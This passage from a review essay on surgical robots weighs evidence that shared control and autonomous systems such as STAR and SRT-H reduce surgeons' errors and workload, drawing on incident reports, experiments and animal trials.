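The possible benefit depends heavily on which record the estimate starts from. If robots took over the steps in which half of operators' errors occur, and halved the errors in those steps, they would prevent about 2% of injuries based on the 7.1% of reported injuries that FDA reporters blamed on mistakes, or about 5% based on the 21% in gynaecology. If a robot could instead bring the lowest-rated surgeons in Birkmeyer's study up to the standard of the highest-rated, and skill explained the whole gap, it would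 prevent 64% of their patients' complications. The assumptions are arbitrary and the figures refer to different patients, but the wide spread shows that these records leave the size of the benefit very uncertain.

Many of the errors also fall outside the work a robot at the operating table would do. More accurate stitching won't help a patient whose sepsis goes unrecognised for days, or whom staff have positioned badly. A machine that recognised a bowel injury on the camera image might help with the missed sepsis, but that is closer to the support for surgeons that Battaglia and colleagues favour than to autonomy.

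Records of teleoperated surgery do not show what errors an autonomous robot would add, but some of the recorded malfunctions suggest what they might be. Alemzadeh and colleagues counted 1,078 reports in which instruments moved without a command, switched on or off by themselves or failed to respond, and these included 52 injuries and 2 deaths. A surgeon at the controls can often see an unintended movement and react. A supervisor who expects the robot to move by itself may take longer to realise that a movement is wrong.

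Robots for hip replacement already share control with the surgeon, and their incident reports show more directly what new failures this can bring. Some of these robots keep the bone-cutting tool inside a virtual fixture. Graefe and colleagues analysed 521 reports from 2017 to 2021, which described 546 events. Most were broken hardware, but in 18 the cutting tool ran outside its boundary, and in 12 the robot moved unexpectedly. In 71 reports, the surgeons stopped using the robot and finished by hand, which they could do because they still had the skill. In four events, the staff had planned the operation for the wrong side of the body, which a more accurate robot would not have corrected.

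## Experiments with shared control

Incident reports cannot show whether help from a machine would have prevented an error. Experiments can come closer, because the same people can do a task with and without that help. Claim 3 is that such help lowers the operator's workload and the number of errors. Researchers have tried two arrangements that stop short of a robot completing a whole stage alone. In one, software adjusts a movement while the clinician is making it. In the other, the clinician hands over one job, such as moving the camera.

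*Human-Robot collaboration in surgery* (Colan, Davila and colleagues, 2025) tabulates 32 studies of robots that actively assist a surgeon. In 22 the robot moved the camera, and in ten it handled tools or tissue. Just over half used the da Vinci Research Kit, an open research robot built from retired first-generation da Vinci hardware. The reviewers rejected 41 of the 96 papers they read in full because they did not report on human factors, so much of the engineering literature has no bearing on claim 3. They also excluded studies in which person and robot jointly control a single movement, and the evidence on those comes from individual experiments.

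### Virtual fixtures

A ruler lets a pencil run freely along its edge and stops it from crossing. A virtual fixture does the same to a surgical instrument, in four steps:

1. The software reads the velocity that the surgeon is commanding.
2. It splits that velocity into a part along the preferred direction and a part across it.
3. It leaves the first part alone and multiplies the second by a number *c* between 0 and 1.
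4. It adds the two parts together and sends the result to the robot's arm.

The output velocity is *v*(along) + *c* × *v*(across). Suppose a surgeon cutting along a line to the right drifts upward, commanding 8 mm per second to the right and 6 mm per second up. With *c* = 0.2, the instrument moves 8 mm per second to the right and 1.2 mm per second up. After one second it is 1.2 mm off the line instead of 6 mm.

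The software splits the movement in the same way near the boundary of a forbidden region. If an artery lies just above the instrument, the software sets the upward part to zero and the instrument slides along the boundary at 8 mm per second. Movements away from the artery go through unchanged.

Splitting the velocity slows a drift but doesn't reverse it, so some designs push the surgeon's hand back toward the path. *An Open-Source ROS 2 Framework for Shared Control in Surgical Teleoperation* (Varga, Fritz and colleagues, 2026) tests one such design on software for the da Vinci Research Kit. The hand controller pushes with a force equal to a stiffness times the distance from the path, minus a damping term that prevents wobbling. At the stiffness used, 80 newtons per metre, a user 5 mm off the path feels 0.4 newtons. At 15 mm the force is 1.2 newtons, about the weight of a 120-gram object,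 which anyone can overpower. A second, "progressive" version pushes half as hard near the path and stiffens further out, reaching the same maximum.

Twenty volunteers, whose experience with remote control ranged from none to advanced, guided a ring along a bent wire in simulation. Each used all three modes, and the team balanced the order across volunteers.

| Average | No guidance | Simple guidance | Progressive guidance |
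|---|---|---|---|
| Contacts with the wire | 31.9 | 20.9 | 24.4 |
| Time | 96 s | 75 s | 84 s |
| "I found the task to be demanding", −3 to +3 | 1.85 | 0.95 | 1.05 |

Simple guidance reduced contacts by a third and time by a fifth, both significantly. The gains from progressive guidance were not significant. Neither version significantly lowered ratings of how demanding the task was once the team corrected for multiple comparisons, but with only twenty people, a real difference in ratings could have gone undetected.

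The volunteers watched a flat screen, so they probably relied on the guidance more than a surgeon with a three-dimensional view would. The software also had the wire's exact position, whereas in a patient it would have to estimate the position of an artery as breathing and the surgeon's cutting moved it. Varga and colleagues cite earlier work in which inaccurate guidance made performance worse. Virtual fixtures in bone surgery avoid part of this problem because bone keeps its shape, but the incident reports on hip robots showed that a cutting tool can still go outside its boundary.

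This kind of guidance differs from the force feedback on the da Vinci 5, which lets the surgeon feel the resistance of real tissue. The evidence for force feedback is somewhat stronger. Varga and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which surgical residents reported lower workload with feedback in simulated and live weight-loss operations. But with feedback the surgeon still makes every decision about the movement, so the trial didn't test shared control.

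### Blending two commands

Blending averages what the person wants with what the software wants. If the person commands a velocity *u*ₕ and the software computes its own, *u*ᵣ, the arm executes

*u* = α*u*ₕ + (1 − α)*u*ᵣ

where α is the person's share of the control, from 0 to 1. When the two roughly agree, the average smooths the movement. Disagreement is harder. Suppose a blood vessel 8 mm wide lies 16 mm ahead of the instrument. The surgeon steers round it to the left, at 6 mm per second sideways and 8 forward. The software steers round it to the right at the same speeds. Either would reach the vessel's depth after two seconds.

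| Surgeon's share, α | Sideways velocity | Position after two seconds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 mm/s left | 12 mm left of centre | Clears the vessel by 8 mm |
| 0.8 | 3.6 mm/s left | 7.2 mm left | Clears it by 3.2 mm |
| 0.5 | 0 | Centre | Hits the vessel |
| 0.2 | 3.6 mm/s right | 7.2 mm right | Clears it by 3.2 mm |
| 0 | 6 mm/s right | 12 mm right | Clears it by 8 mm |

Both plans are safe, but any share between one third and two thirds drives the instrument into the vessel. A real surgeon would anticipate the collision and push harder. To follow the left-hand route at α = 0.5 while the software keeps steering right, the surgeon would have to command 18 mm per second to the left instead of 6, which is more work than steering without help.

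Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAPS*, found something similar outside medicine when 14 people used a gamepad to control a simulated robot arm in tasks such as putting cups on plates. With a fixed half-and-half blend of the person's and robot's commands, workload on NASA-TLX was 53 out of 100, against 49 with no help, and people succeeded 44% of the time either way. The team suggests this was probably because one task needed a long movement in the opposite direction to the robot's, which a half-and-half blend largely cancels. Two other rules lowered workload to 31 and 32. In one, the robot gives way completely whenever the person touches the controls, and in the other, the robot's share rises when the two commands point the same way and falls when they point apart. When the team repeated the study on a physical robot arm, all three rules lowered workload, so the failure of the fixed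 blend depended on the task.

In the vessel example, the agreement rule in *SAPS* would avoid the collision by giving the software about 84% of the control, because the two commands still point mostly forward. The instrument would pass the vessel on the right, which would alarm a surgeon who had seen a reason to go left. A designer could give the surgeon the final word in every disagreement, but then the software could never correct a surgeon who was wrong. Blending can prevent an operator's errors only if the software sometimes overrides the operator, which is hard to reconcile with the promise that the clinician stays in charge.

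### Moving the camera

On a da Vinci console, the surgeon presses a pedal to move the camera, and the instruments freeze until the surgeon releases the pedal. Automating the camera removes this interruption and leaves the cutting and stitching to the surgeon, which may be why researchers have studied it more than any other kind of assistance.

In *Automating Endoscope Motion in Robotic Surgery* (Da Col, Caccianiga and colleagues, 2021), software moves the camera using the positions of both instrument tips, which it gets from sensors in the robot's joints. It points the camera at the midpoint between the tips and sets its distance at 10 cm plus half the gap between them, so bringing the instruments together zooms in. In another mode the camera follows one instrument at a fixed distance. The surgeon can switch modes or take back the camera with a pedal.

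Ten doctors, three residents and seven specialist urologists, each rebuilt a bladder from pig bowel twice, once moving the camera themselves and once with the automatic camera, in random order. They had five minutes to get used to the automatic camera. The total time was about the same (p = 0.85), but the automatic camera significantly reduced the time in which an instrument was out of view (p = 0.022). That could matter to patients, because an instrument off the screen can tear or burn tissue without anyone noticing. The camera's rule nearly guarantees this improvement, since it keeps the camera on the instruments. The rule doesn't take anatomy into account, so the camera won't turn toward bleeding elsewhere unless the surgeon moves an instrument there or takes over.

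The doctors gave the automatic camera 73 out of 100 on a standard usability scale, where 68 is usually considered good. They did not rate the ordinary camera, so it's unclear which they found easier to use. According to Colan and colleagues, the less experienced surgeons benefited more and gave higher scores.

Simpler exercises have produced larger savings. In a study described in the review, ten people moved objects between targets about 25% faster with a camera that changed its behaviour with the phase of the task. An earlier version of Da Col's system lowered NASA-TLX scores in a similar exercise. Stitching probably explains the difference, because the bladder exercise included 16 needle passes and a better camera position does little to speed up a stitch.

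*AutoCam* (2025) tested a second camera that positions itself to give the surgeon another view of the scene. Six people guided a ring along a wire with one hand, using the main camera alone, with a fixed second camera, or with the automatic one. There were no statistically significant differences in workload. On average, physical demand and time pressure were lowest with the automatic camera, but frustration was highest, and mental demand was similar across all three setups. Six people are too few to settle the matter, but a camera that moves on its own may well frustrate people even if it reduces physical effort.

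Automatic camera control is already on sale. Moon Surgical's Maestro, the system in Agler's slides that keeps a chosen instrument centred, holds the camera in keyhole surgery while the surgeon uses handheld instruments at the operating table. It resembles Da Col's single-instrument mode, but it finds the instrument in the image, while theirs uses joint sensors. Da Col and colleagues mention two earlier systems. Researchers linked a camera arm called AESOP to an eye tracker so that it centred whatever the surgeon was looking at, and the AutoLap could follow an instrument the surgeon had picked. An assistant usually holds the camera in handheld keyhole surgery, so a fair test of Maestro would compare it with that assistant. Console experiments compare the automatic camera with the surgeon's own pedal, so their results may not apply to Maestro.

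### Suction, needles and tissue

Bleeding tends to add work when the surgeon is already busy, so suction is an obvious task to hand over to the robot. In *A neurotechnological aid for semi-autonomous suction in robotic-assisted surgery*, Barragan, Yang and colleagues (2022) gave ten people a stitching exercise on a da Vinci Research Kit while a simulator produced bleeding. In one condition, participants did their own suction, tapping a pedal to switch between their main instruments and the suction tool. In the other, a neural network found the blood in the camera image and the robot moved the suction tool to it.

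| Average | Own suction | Robot's suction | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 486 s | 334 s | Yes |
| Switches between tools | 11.2 | 0.8 | Yes |
| Share of time one main instrument was idle | 48% | 21% | Yes |
| Blood detected in the field | 13% | 14% | No |
| Workload reported by participants | 35.1 | 23.0 | Yes |
| Workload index from brain and eye sensors | 0.585 | 0.527 | No |

The robot cleared the blood no better than people did, but it saved time because participants could keep stitching while it worked. Workload scores fell by 12 points out of a possible 60 (the sum of six ratings out of 10), equivalent to about 20 points on the usual 100-point scale. The sensor data showed a similar trend but didn't confirm the drop, so it is unclear how much of it reflects mental capacity and how much reflects relief at not having to change tools.

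The robot in this experiment helped only when the sensors indicated that the user was overloaded. The detector was right about 80% of the time. But the team trained it by labelling stitching with bleeding as high workload and stitching without bleeding as low, so it may partly have learned how people's eyes respond to blood on the screen. The Purdue dissertation *Controlling Cognitive Demands with Semi-Autonomous Suction Framework for Robotic-assisted Surgery* describes an earlier experiment in which robotic suction also reduced time and reported workload, without depending on workload sensors. Both experiments compared the robot with suction by hand, but neither compared sensor-triggered help with help that is always on, so the brain sensors may add nothing.

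The choice of comparison also matters because in most operations a bedside assistant does the suction, so the surgeon doesn't have to switch tools. Two of the studies in Colan's review compared a robot with a human assistant, one in helping with stitching and the other in holding tissue taut for the surgeon to cut. Performance was about equal in both. A robot that matches a good assistant could still be valuable in a hospital short of staff, but there it would fill in for a missing assistant rather than reduce the surgeon's workload.

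In other tasks, the benefit of automation depended on which part the machine took. One robot in the review passed the needle between instruments automatically. It cut the time for grasping and pulling by 60% but the time for the whole stitch by only 20%, which implies that grasping and pulling had taken about a third of the total. In a simulated exercise, one operator had to hold tissue while another cut it with an electric tool. Teams of a person and software always succeeded, and they had fewer collisions when the software did the cutting. People rated cutting about twice as demanding as holding the tissue. These results weaken the case for the usual proposal that the machine should take the simple supporting job and leave the critical step to the surgeon.

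Some of the most encouraging results come from very small studies. In *Task segmentation based on transition state clustering for surgical robot assistance* (2024), software recognised which step of a pick-and-place exercise the user had reached and helped position the tool. Task time fell by about 13% and workload by about 27%, but there were only four participants, all in their early twenties with no surgical training, and each did three trials with the help and three without.

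### How much control to hand over

The best evidence on how much help is enough comes from an unusual machine. In an ordinary colonoscopy, a doctor pushes a flexible tube with a camera through the bowel, which stretches the bowel and hurts. Martin, Scaglioni and colleagues (2020), in *Enabling the future of colonoscopy with intelligent and autonomous magnetic manipulation*, pulled a softer tube from the front instead. A robot arm moves a large magnet over the abdomen, and a small magnet in the tube's tip follows it. The pull changes with the distance and angle between the magnets, so the same hand movement can have different effects at different moments. The team built three ways of controlling it:

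- With magnet control, the user moves the outer magnet and tries to predict what the tip will do. The team classed this as level 0.
- With tip control, the user steers the tip in the camera picture and the software works out how to move the magnet. This is level 1.
- With automatic steering, the software finds the open channel of the bowel in the picture and follows it, while the user watches and can override it. This is level 3.

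Ten people with no endoscopy experience tried to navigate a latex colon from one end to the other within 20 minutes, five times in each mode.

| | Magnet control | Tip control | Automatic steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeeded | 29 of 50 | 48 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Average time when successful | 11 min 8 s | 4 min 6 s | 4 min 14 s |
| Mental demand | 79 | 29 | 18 |
| Overall workload | 71 | 25 | 17 |

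Tip control cut the workload by 46 points and the time by almost two thirds. Automatic steering cut the workload by another 8 points and saved no time. Most of the benefit therefore came from tip control, which let the person keep steering continuously without having to work out the physics. Everyone used the modes in the same order, from least help to most, so practice may account for some of the improvement, and the extra gain from automatic steering, the last mode, is probably smaller than it looks. In automatic mode, the software steered 91% of the time on average, but users had to intervene at least once in 38 of the 50 runs, most often at sharp bends where the channel had gone out of view.

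Two people without endoscopy experience then tried all three modes and a standard endoscope in live pigs. A pig's colon is a spiral and harder to navigate than a person's.

| | Standard endoscope | Magnet control | Tip control | Automatic steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to a mark 45 cm in, first pig | 1 min 39 s | 9 min 4 s | 2 min 20 s | 3 min 9 s |
| Time to a mark 85 cm in, second pig | 3 min 29 s | Never got there | 8 min 36 s | 9 min 39 s |
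| Overall workload | 60 | 60 | 18 | 19 |
| Frustration | 63 | 81 | 18 | 28 |

In the pigs, automatic steering lost its small advantage. It was slower and more frustrating than tip control, and no less work overall. The standard endoscope was fastest, but the comparison favoured it because the team counted only the quickest attempts with it and put the marks where it had stopped. The operators found tip control far easier than the standard endoscope, even though it took them two and a half times as long in the second pig.

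### Less work or fewer mistakes

Perceived workload fell in most of these experiments, partly because the machine did some of the work. *Learning From a Steady Hand* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which eight people handled a micropipette, a fine tube for moving tiny amounts of liquid, under a microscope. Their average workload score was 73 out of 100 by hand, 40 with a robot that steadied the tool while they guided it, and 9 when an autonomous agent did the task. The score of 9 mainly reflects how little the users had to do, and is not evidence that they would have noticed a mistake or could have taken over.

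Advocates of autonomy argue that surgeons will use the capacity it frees for more important decisions. An experiment could test this by hiding something in the task, such as an unexpected vessel, and counting how often people miss it with and without help. None of the experiments above did this. Colan and colleagues mention NASA-TLX in their summaries of six of the 32 studies and report lower workload in many more, but only a few of the summaries include a comparison of accuracy, collisions or success. The drop in wire contacts with Varga's simple guidance is one of the clearer results on errors, but touching a simulated wire is very different from injuring a patient.

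People also differ in how much help they want. Colan and colleagues found that 20 of the 32 studies discussed the problem of matching the robot's behaviour to individual surgeons' preferences. Some robots learn those preferences over repeated sessions, which takes time that hospitals may not have. Zhou and colleagues cite a study of 17 people using a shared-control robot, four of them with spinal cord injuries, in which some participants preferred keeping control to performing better. Surgeons may have a stronger preference for control because they are responsible for the outcome.

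### What reached patients

None of the 32 studies in the review measured patient outcomes. About 62% used artificial models, and the rest used simulations or tissue outside the body. The review's criteria included only those settings, so it may have missed a trial in patients. However, Battaglia and colleagues, whose older search had no such limit, also found no outcome study.

Researchers have taken measurements during live operations in joint replacement, where some robots use virtual fixtures. The 2026 study *Acetabular-only robot-assisted total hip arthroplasty is associated with lower surgeon stress index* found that surgeons had lower physiological stress and perceived workload when they used a robot for the hip socket than in conventional operations. The study did not randomize patients, so surgeons may have used the robot in easier cases. It also tested only half of claim 3, the surgeon's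 strain.

The magnetic endoscope has gone further than most such systems, with tests in latex models, then pigs, then people. In October 2023 a team at Vanderbilt University tried it in five patients. Clendening (2023), in *VISE-affiliated researchers conduct phase 1 trial of novel magnetic endoscope for colonoscopies*, wrote that the work included a demonstration of "assistive autonomy". Keith Obstein, one of the two lead investigators, told Discoveries in Medicine that the system performed as intended, with no perforations, bleeding or injuries to the bowel wall, and that the patients were awake and tolerated it remarkably well.

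The trial's design weakens its evidence on comfort and safety. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Visualization of the Colon Through Use of the Magnetic Flexible Endoscope (MFE)*, each patient first had a standard colonoscopy under sedation, then the magnetic one during recovery, without further sedation. Residual sedation may therefore explain some of their comfort. The trial had no comparison group, and it excluded people with a previous failed colonoscopy and those with a waist of 96 cm or more, for whom the magnets have to work at a greater distance. None of the five patients had complications, but the true rate could still be as high as about 45%.

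Manfredi and colleagues conclude that the evidence shows robotic and semi-autonomous colonoscopy is feasible but does not establish that it is clinically effective. More trials are on the way. Epistemonikos' *Visualization of the Colon Through Use of the Magnetic Flexible Endoscope (MFE)* (2025) lists a trial of the same endoscope in people with inflammatory bowel disease, and ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Feasibility trial of magnetic assisted colonoscope platform* describes a trial in ten people of a magnetic colonoscope that navigates on its own. The second trial has a single group, so it cannot show whether automatic steering is better for patients than steering by a doctor.

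## Tests of robots that operate on their own

In the shared-control experiments, a person kept steering or did the rest of the task. Giving a robot a whole step is a stricter test of claim 3, that machine help reduces errors and the operator's workload, because no one is steering to correct the robot's mistakes. Hospitals already use robots that work this way on bone and in a few narrow tasks. For most soft organs, the evidence comes from artificial tissue, organs removed from the body (ex vivo) and small numbers of living animals (in vivo).

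### Robots that already work on patients

Orthopaedic surgeons were among the first to let a robot cut by itself. *Robot Autonomy for Surgery* (Yip and Das, 2017) describes how the ROBODOC, sold by THINK Surgical, shapes a knee for an implant. The surgeon fixes titanium pins in the patient's leg, and a CT scan records the positions of the pins and bone. Software draws up a milling plan, which the surgeon checks. During the operation, the robot uses the pins to match the scan to the leg, then mills the bone while the surgeon watches. In clinical trials, it left a smoother cavity, closer to the plan, than surgeons did by hand. THINK Surgical also makes the TSolution One, the level 3 bone robot in the FDA count.

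The plan stays valid because bone doesn't change shape between the scan and the operation. On the Mako, another bone robot, the surgeon holds the cutting tool and virtual fixtures limit where it can go. Yip and Das see little technical reason for the surgeon to hold it. They attribute the arrangement to how much of the procedure the FDA deemed safe to hand over to a computer when approving the robot.

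Other autonomous or partly autonomous devices do similarly well-defined jobs.

| Device | What it does | Why the job suits a robot |
|---|---|---|
| ROBODOC, TSolution One | Mills bone for an implant | Bone keeps its shape |
| NeuroMate | Positions itself for inserting instruments into the brain | The skull gives a rigid frame of reference |
| CyberKnife | Aims radiation at tumours | Nothing touches the tissue |
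| ARTAS | Harvests hair follicles | The target is on the skin, in plain view |
| Veebot | Draws blood | One needle, one vein |
| AquaBeam | Removes prostate tissue with a water jet | The surgeon completes the treatment map first |

The CyberKnife shows that a robot can operate autonomously on a moving target. Because breathing moves the tumour, the system takes periodic X-rays, follows markers on a close-fitting vest, and uses the relationship between the X-rays and the markers to update the tumour's position. No instrument pulls the tumour out of shape, so the plan only has to be adjusted for position.

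Failure also does little harm in several of these jobs. A botched hair graft wastes one hair and a missed vein means a second needle stick, so a robot can be useful at a success rate that nobody would accept for cutting an artery. *Autonomous Robotic Laparoscopic Surgery for Intestinal Anastomosis* (Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues, 2022) lists the TSolution One, the ARTAS and the Veebot as proven examples of autonomy, but gives no success rates for them.

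In trials of needle placement, the NeuroMate located targets in the head to within 2 mm without a frame to hold the head still, although it was more accurate with one. The MRBot, which automatically places radioactive seeds near a tumour, was still experimental when Yip and Das wrote about it. *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* (Gao, Chu and colleagues, 2026) lists targeted injections into the retina among the tasks that robots have done autonomously in living animals.

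MedTech Dive reported the first use on a patient of the Polaris, a cataract surgery robot from Horizon Surgical Systems. Horizon describes it as "robot-enabled", and MedTech Dive's report doesn't include its level of autonomy. The surgeon, Uday Devgan, praised "a new level of control", which suggests Devgan was steering at least part of the time. The operation is therefore weak evidence that a robot can remove a cataract by itself.

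### Why soft tissue is harder

A review of the field, *Hey Siri! Perform a type 3 hysterectomy*, compares autonomous surgery with self-driving cars, in which the instruments are the car and the anatomy is the road and everything around it. The reviewers think the anatomy is the main difficulty. It differs from patient to patient, and neighbouring organs can have similar textures. A loop of bowel also shifts as the patient breathes, contracts by itself, swells during surgery and stretches when an instrument pulls on it.

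A patient's breathing alone could move the bowel enough for a robot to misplace stitches. In one set of bench tests, Saeidi and colleagues moved artificial bowel by 3 mm, 14 times a minute, to imitate breathing. They wanted stitches 3 mm apart, so a robot that ignored the movement could have put one stitch where the next belonged.

Each cut puts the robot's map of the organ out of date. *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* (2026), which describes a robot that removes part of a kidney, identifies only three earlier studies in which a robot removed a complete tumour mass. None of them updated the imaging as the tissue deformed and instruments blocked the view. In the earliest, from 2016, the robot removed rubber tumours from silicone pads.

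Prostate surgery is a partial exception. Robots have cut away prostate tissue since the PROBOT of 1991, and the AquaBeam does so in hospitals today. But the AquaBeam cuts a gland that stays roughly in place, and it doesn't have to grasp or rejoin anything.

Bleeding adds another difficulty. Gao and colleagues built scene-recognition software whose typical errors occurred when blood or smoke covered the camera's view.

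### Planning each stitch from images

The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) sews together two cut ends of bowel. Surgeons call this an anastomosis and do more than a million a year in the United States. Uneven stitches can let the join leak. Krieger's group has developed STAR for more than a decade, first at Children's National, a hospital in Washington, and then at Johns Hopkins. Engineers wrote out its procedure in advance, and in the 2022 version a stitch goes as follows:

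1. Someone places small dots that glow in near-infrared light on the corners of the bowel. A special camera can follow them through blood and thin layers of tissue.
2. A neural network uses the last two seconds of the dots' movement to detect the pause between breaths.
3. During the pause, the camera system projects a pattern of light onto the bowel and reconstructs its surface in three dimensions.
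4. Software lays out a row of stitches between the dots. It offers one plan with even spacing and another with extra stitches in the corners, where leaks are harder to prevent. It discards plans in which the tool would hit tissue.
5. The operator chooses a plan.
6. A robot arm places the stitch, waits for an assistant to clear the loose thread, and pulls the stitch tight.
7. The cameras measure the bowel again. If it has moved more than 3 mm, the system asks the operator to start a new plan. Otherwise it goes on to the next stitch.

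The breathing detector was right in about 92% of bench tests and 90% of samples from live pigs. But STAR couldn't detect when it had missed a stitch, so the operator had to notice, shift the tool slightly and repeat the stitch.

The 2016 version depended much more on people. The surgeon checked every sub-step, the bowel lay outside the body, and the robot completed only 57.8% of its stitches without an adjustment. It operated on four live pigs, which all survived without complications, according to Children's National's *Supervised Autonomous In Vivo Robotic Surgery on Soft Tissues is Feasible*. In its abstract, *Supervised autonomous robotic soft tissue surgery* (2016) described the outcome as superior to expert surgeons' work, based on measures such as even spacing and the pressure at which the join leaked. The robot's fastest operation took 35 minutes, compared with 8 minutes for the surgeon.

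Saeidi and colleagues ran their main comparison for the 2022 version on artificial bowel. Four surgeons each did the same job once with a da Vinci and once with handheld keyhole instruments.

| Average | STAR (5 joins) | da Vinci (4 joins) | Handheld (4 joins) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra attempts per stitch | 0.17 | 0.44 | 1.03 |
| Time | 55 min | 32 min | 51 min |
| Gap between stitches | 3.05 mm | 1.58 mm | 2.28 mm |
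| Standard deviation of the gap | 0.80 mm | 0.65 mm | 1.04 mm |
| Standard deviation as a share of the gap | 26% | 41% | 45% |
| The same share for stitch depth | 30% | 33% | 54% |

STAR placed 83% of its stitches correctly at the first attempt and needed significantly fewer extra attempts than the surgeons. The surgeons corrected their own misses, but a person had to step in when STAR missed. That happened 20 times in 118 stitches, or four times per join, and 12 of the 20 were at the corners.

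STAR's stitch spacing varied least relative to the average gap, but in millimetres the da Vinci surgeons' spacing varied less. Saeidi and colleagues used the relative measure because smaller gaps naturally vary less, which is reasonable. However, they had programmed STAR to leave 3 mm between stitches and asked the surgeons only to stitch as they would in a patient, and the surgeons chose smaller gaps. The comparison shows that STAR kept to its target, but not necessarily that its joins would hold better.

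STAR took 23 minutes longer than the da Vinci, mostly because planning and supervision took about 20 minutes per join. Deliberately low speed limits accounted for the rest. The study measured time, accuracy and the quality of the join, but not the operator's workload, so it tests only the half of claim 3 about errors.

The team then operated on four live pigs through small cuts. As a control, a surgeon operated on a fifth pig with handheld instruments. A week later the team removed the joined bowel and raised the pressure inside until it leaked or reached 1.2 pounds per square inch (psi), a limit set to preserve the tissue.

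| | Pig 1 | Pig 2 | Pig 3 | Pig 4 | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stitches | 24 | 17 | 24 | 21 | 21 |
| Corrections to needle placement | 4 | 7 | 11 | 7 | 9 |
| Time | 60 min | 56 min | 66 min | 67 min | 26 min |
| Pressure the join held | 0.23 psi | 0.12 psi | 1.2 psi | 1.2 psi | 1.2 psi |

In pigs, STAR placed 66% of its 86 stitches correctly on the first attempt, compared with 83% on artificial bowel. Saeidi and colleagues attribute the difference to variation in the pigs' size, swollen tissue that didn't fit the tool, escaping gas and bending of the tool where it passed through the body wall. The surgeon placed 57% correctly, but made only 21 stitches, so the difference from STAR could easily be due to chance.

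The leak tests only partly support the paper's conclusion that the robot could match expert surgeons. Two of the robot's four joins held as much pressure as the surgeon's, but the other two gave way at about a fifth and a tenth of that pressure. There was only one control animal, so nobody can tell whether a surgeon's joins would have varied as much. Under the microscope, the robot's joins had healed about as well as the surgeon's.

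The robot also operated less independently in live pigs than on the bench. For safety, the operator adjusted its position before the first stitch and approved every firing of the needle. A person also corrected 29 stitches, about seven in each operation described as autonomous. A 2024 review, *Autonomous Robotic Surgery*, nevertheless describes STAR as needing only human approval of its plan.

### Learning from recorded operations

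STAR's engineers had to work out a procedure for bowel stitching, and a different operation would need a new one. Krieger's newer robot instead learns by imitating recordings of people operating a da Vinci Research Kit (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *SRT-H*). It was trained on the middle part of a gallbladder removal, in which the surgeon clips the bile duct and artery leading to the gallbladder and cuts each one between the clips.

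The system has two models. According to the summary *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a high-level model takes the five most recent camera frames every three seconds and produces three things:

- the next step in words, such as "place second clip on left tube";
- a yes-or-no flag for whether something needs correcting;
- a correction in words, such as "move right arm to the right".

The low-level model receives the correction if the flag is on and the step if it is off. It combines that instruction with pictures from the main camera and two small cameras on the instruments to generate about two seconds of arm movement, and then the cycle repeats. Because the instructions are in ordinary words, a surgeon can follow and override them.

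The corrections matter because errors compound over a long procedure. Clipping and cutting consists of 17 tasks. If, for illustration, a robot completed each task 98% of the time and could never recover from a mistake, it would finish all 17 only 71% of the time (0.98¹⁷). If it recovered from nine in ten of its mistakes, each task would succeed 99.8% of the time and the whole sequence 97%. According to the team's project page, *SRT-H* (2025), this compounding is one of the main obstacles to longer autonomous operations.

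To teach the robot to recover from mistakes, people deliberately put the instruments in bad positions, for example where the gripper had missed the tissue, and recorded how to get out of them. In Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025), Krieger said the hardest part was predicting how the robot might fail and adding those failures to the training data.

*ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that the recordings came from two research assistants without clinical roles, although Krieger and others have described them as coming from expert surgeons. The assistants, trained by a surgical resident, made more than 18,000 short demonstrations on 34 pig gallbladders. Using research assistants is encouraging for the cost of training robots, but it also means that the robot learned one resident's technique at second hand, so crediting it with a master surgeon's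 tacit knowledge would be a mistake.

The robot operated on eight pig gallbladders that it had not seen in training. It completed all 17 tasks on each one, and nobody had to take over. It corrected itself about six times per operation, according to ZME Science. In one video, the clip applier moves toward both tubes, and the high-level model redirects it to one. The team also dyed some tissue red to imitate blood, which the robot had never seen, and it still performed well.

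The high-level model chose the right next step 97% of the time and set the correction flag properly 95% of the time, but it picked the right correction from 18 possible movements only 70% of the time. The robot could still succeed, probably because the model replaces a poor correction within a few seconds. Replacing a correction would help less during an irreversible action, such as a cut.

The robot was compared with only one expert surgeon, who did the same steps on the same tissue using instruments altered to make the motions without clipping or cutting. The robot moved less and more smoothly than the surgeon, but took about 41% longer. Krieger said the team ran it slowly so that people could intervene.

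People had also removed much of the difficulty before the robot started. Hansen and colleagues describe how they prepared the organs for the recordings, and the test organs presumably received similar treatment:

- A person dissected the tissue until the duct and the artery were clearly visible.
- The team rejected about 10% of the organs because of unusual anatomy, such as an artery that crossed the duct.
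- A third robot arm and a custom rack held the organ still, and a clamp stopped bile from leaking out.

During the test itself, staff loaded the clips and changed the tools, as a nurse would.

The most important limitation of the test is that some organs were rejected. Surgeons who injure the main bile duct during gallbladder removal have often mistaken it for the duct they meant to cut, and unusual anatomy makes this mistake easier to make. The robot never had to identify the structures, because its instructions refer to a "left tube" and a "right tube" and it could succeed without knowing which was the artery. In eight of the 17 tasks, the instrument simply returns to its starting position, which makes the run of successes sound longer than it was.

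### Living animals in 2026

Krieger said in July 2025 that tests on live pigs would come next. A different group has since tested an imitation-learning robot on live rabbits. Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) reported in September, in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, that the robot had removed the appendix in three of four animals. They believe this was the first time a learned system had activated an electric cutting tool in a living animal. The team is based in Seoul, and many of its members work for the robotics company Rosota.

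The team collected its training data with ordinary keyhole instruments instead of a robot. Surgeons still do most keyhole surgery by hand, and their movements go unrecorded. The team clipped a small device to each instrument's shaft. Its three sensors measured how the shaft tilted and rolled, how deep it went, and how far the jaws opened. A surgeon then operated on four live rabbits, producing 849 usable demonstrations and 135 minutes of data.

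Synchronising the sensors was essential. On an early version of the device, the depth reading lagged the tilt reading by about a third of a second. In simulation, a robot trained on the uncorrected data lifted the appendix in 19% of runs, compared with 81% after the team corrected the delays.

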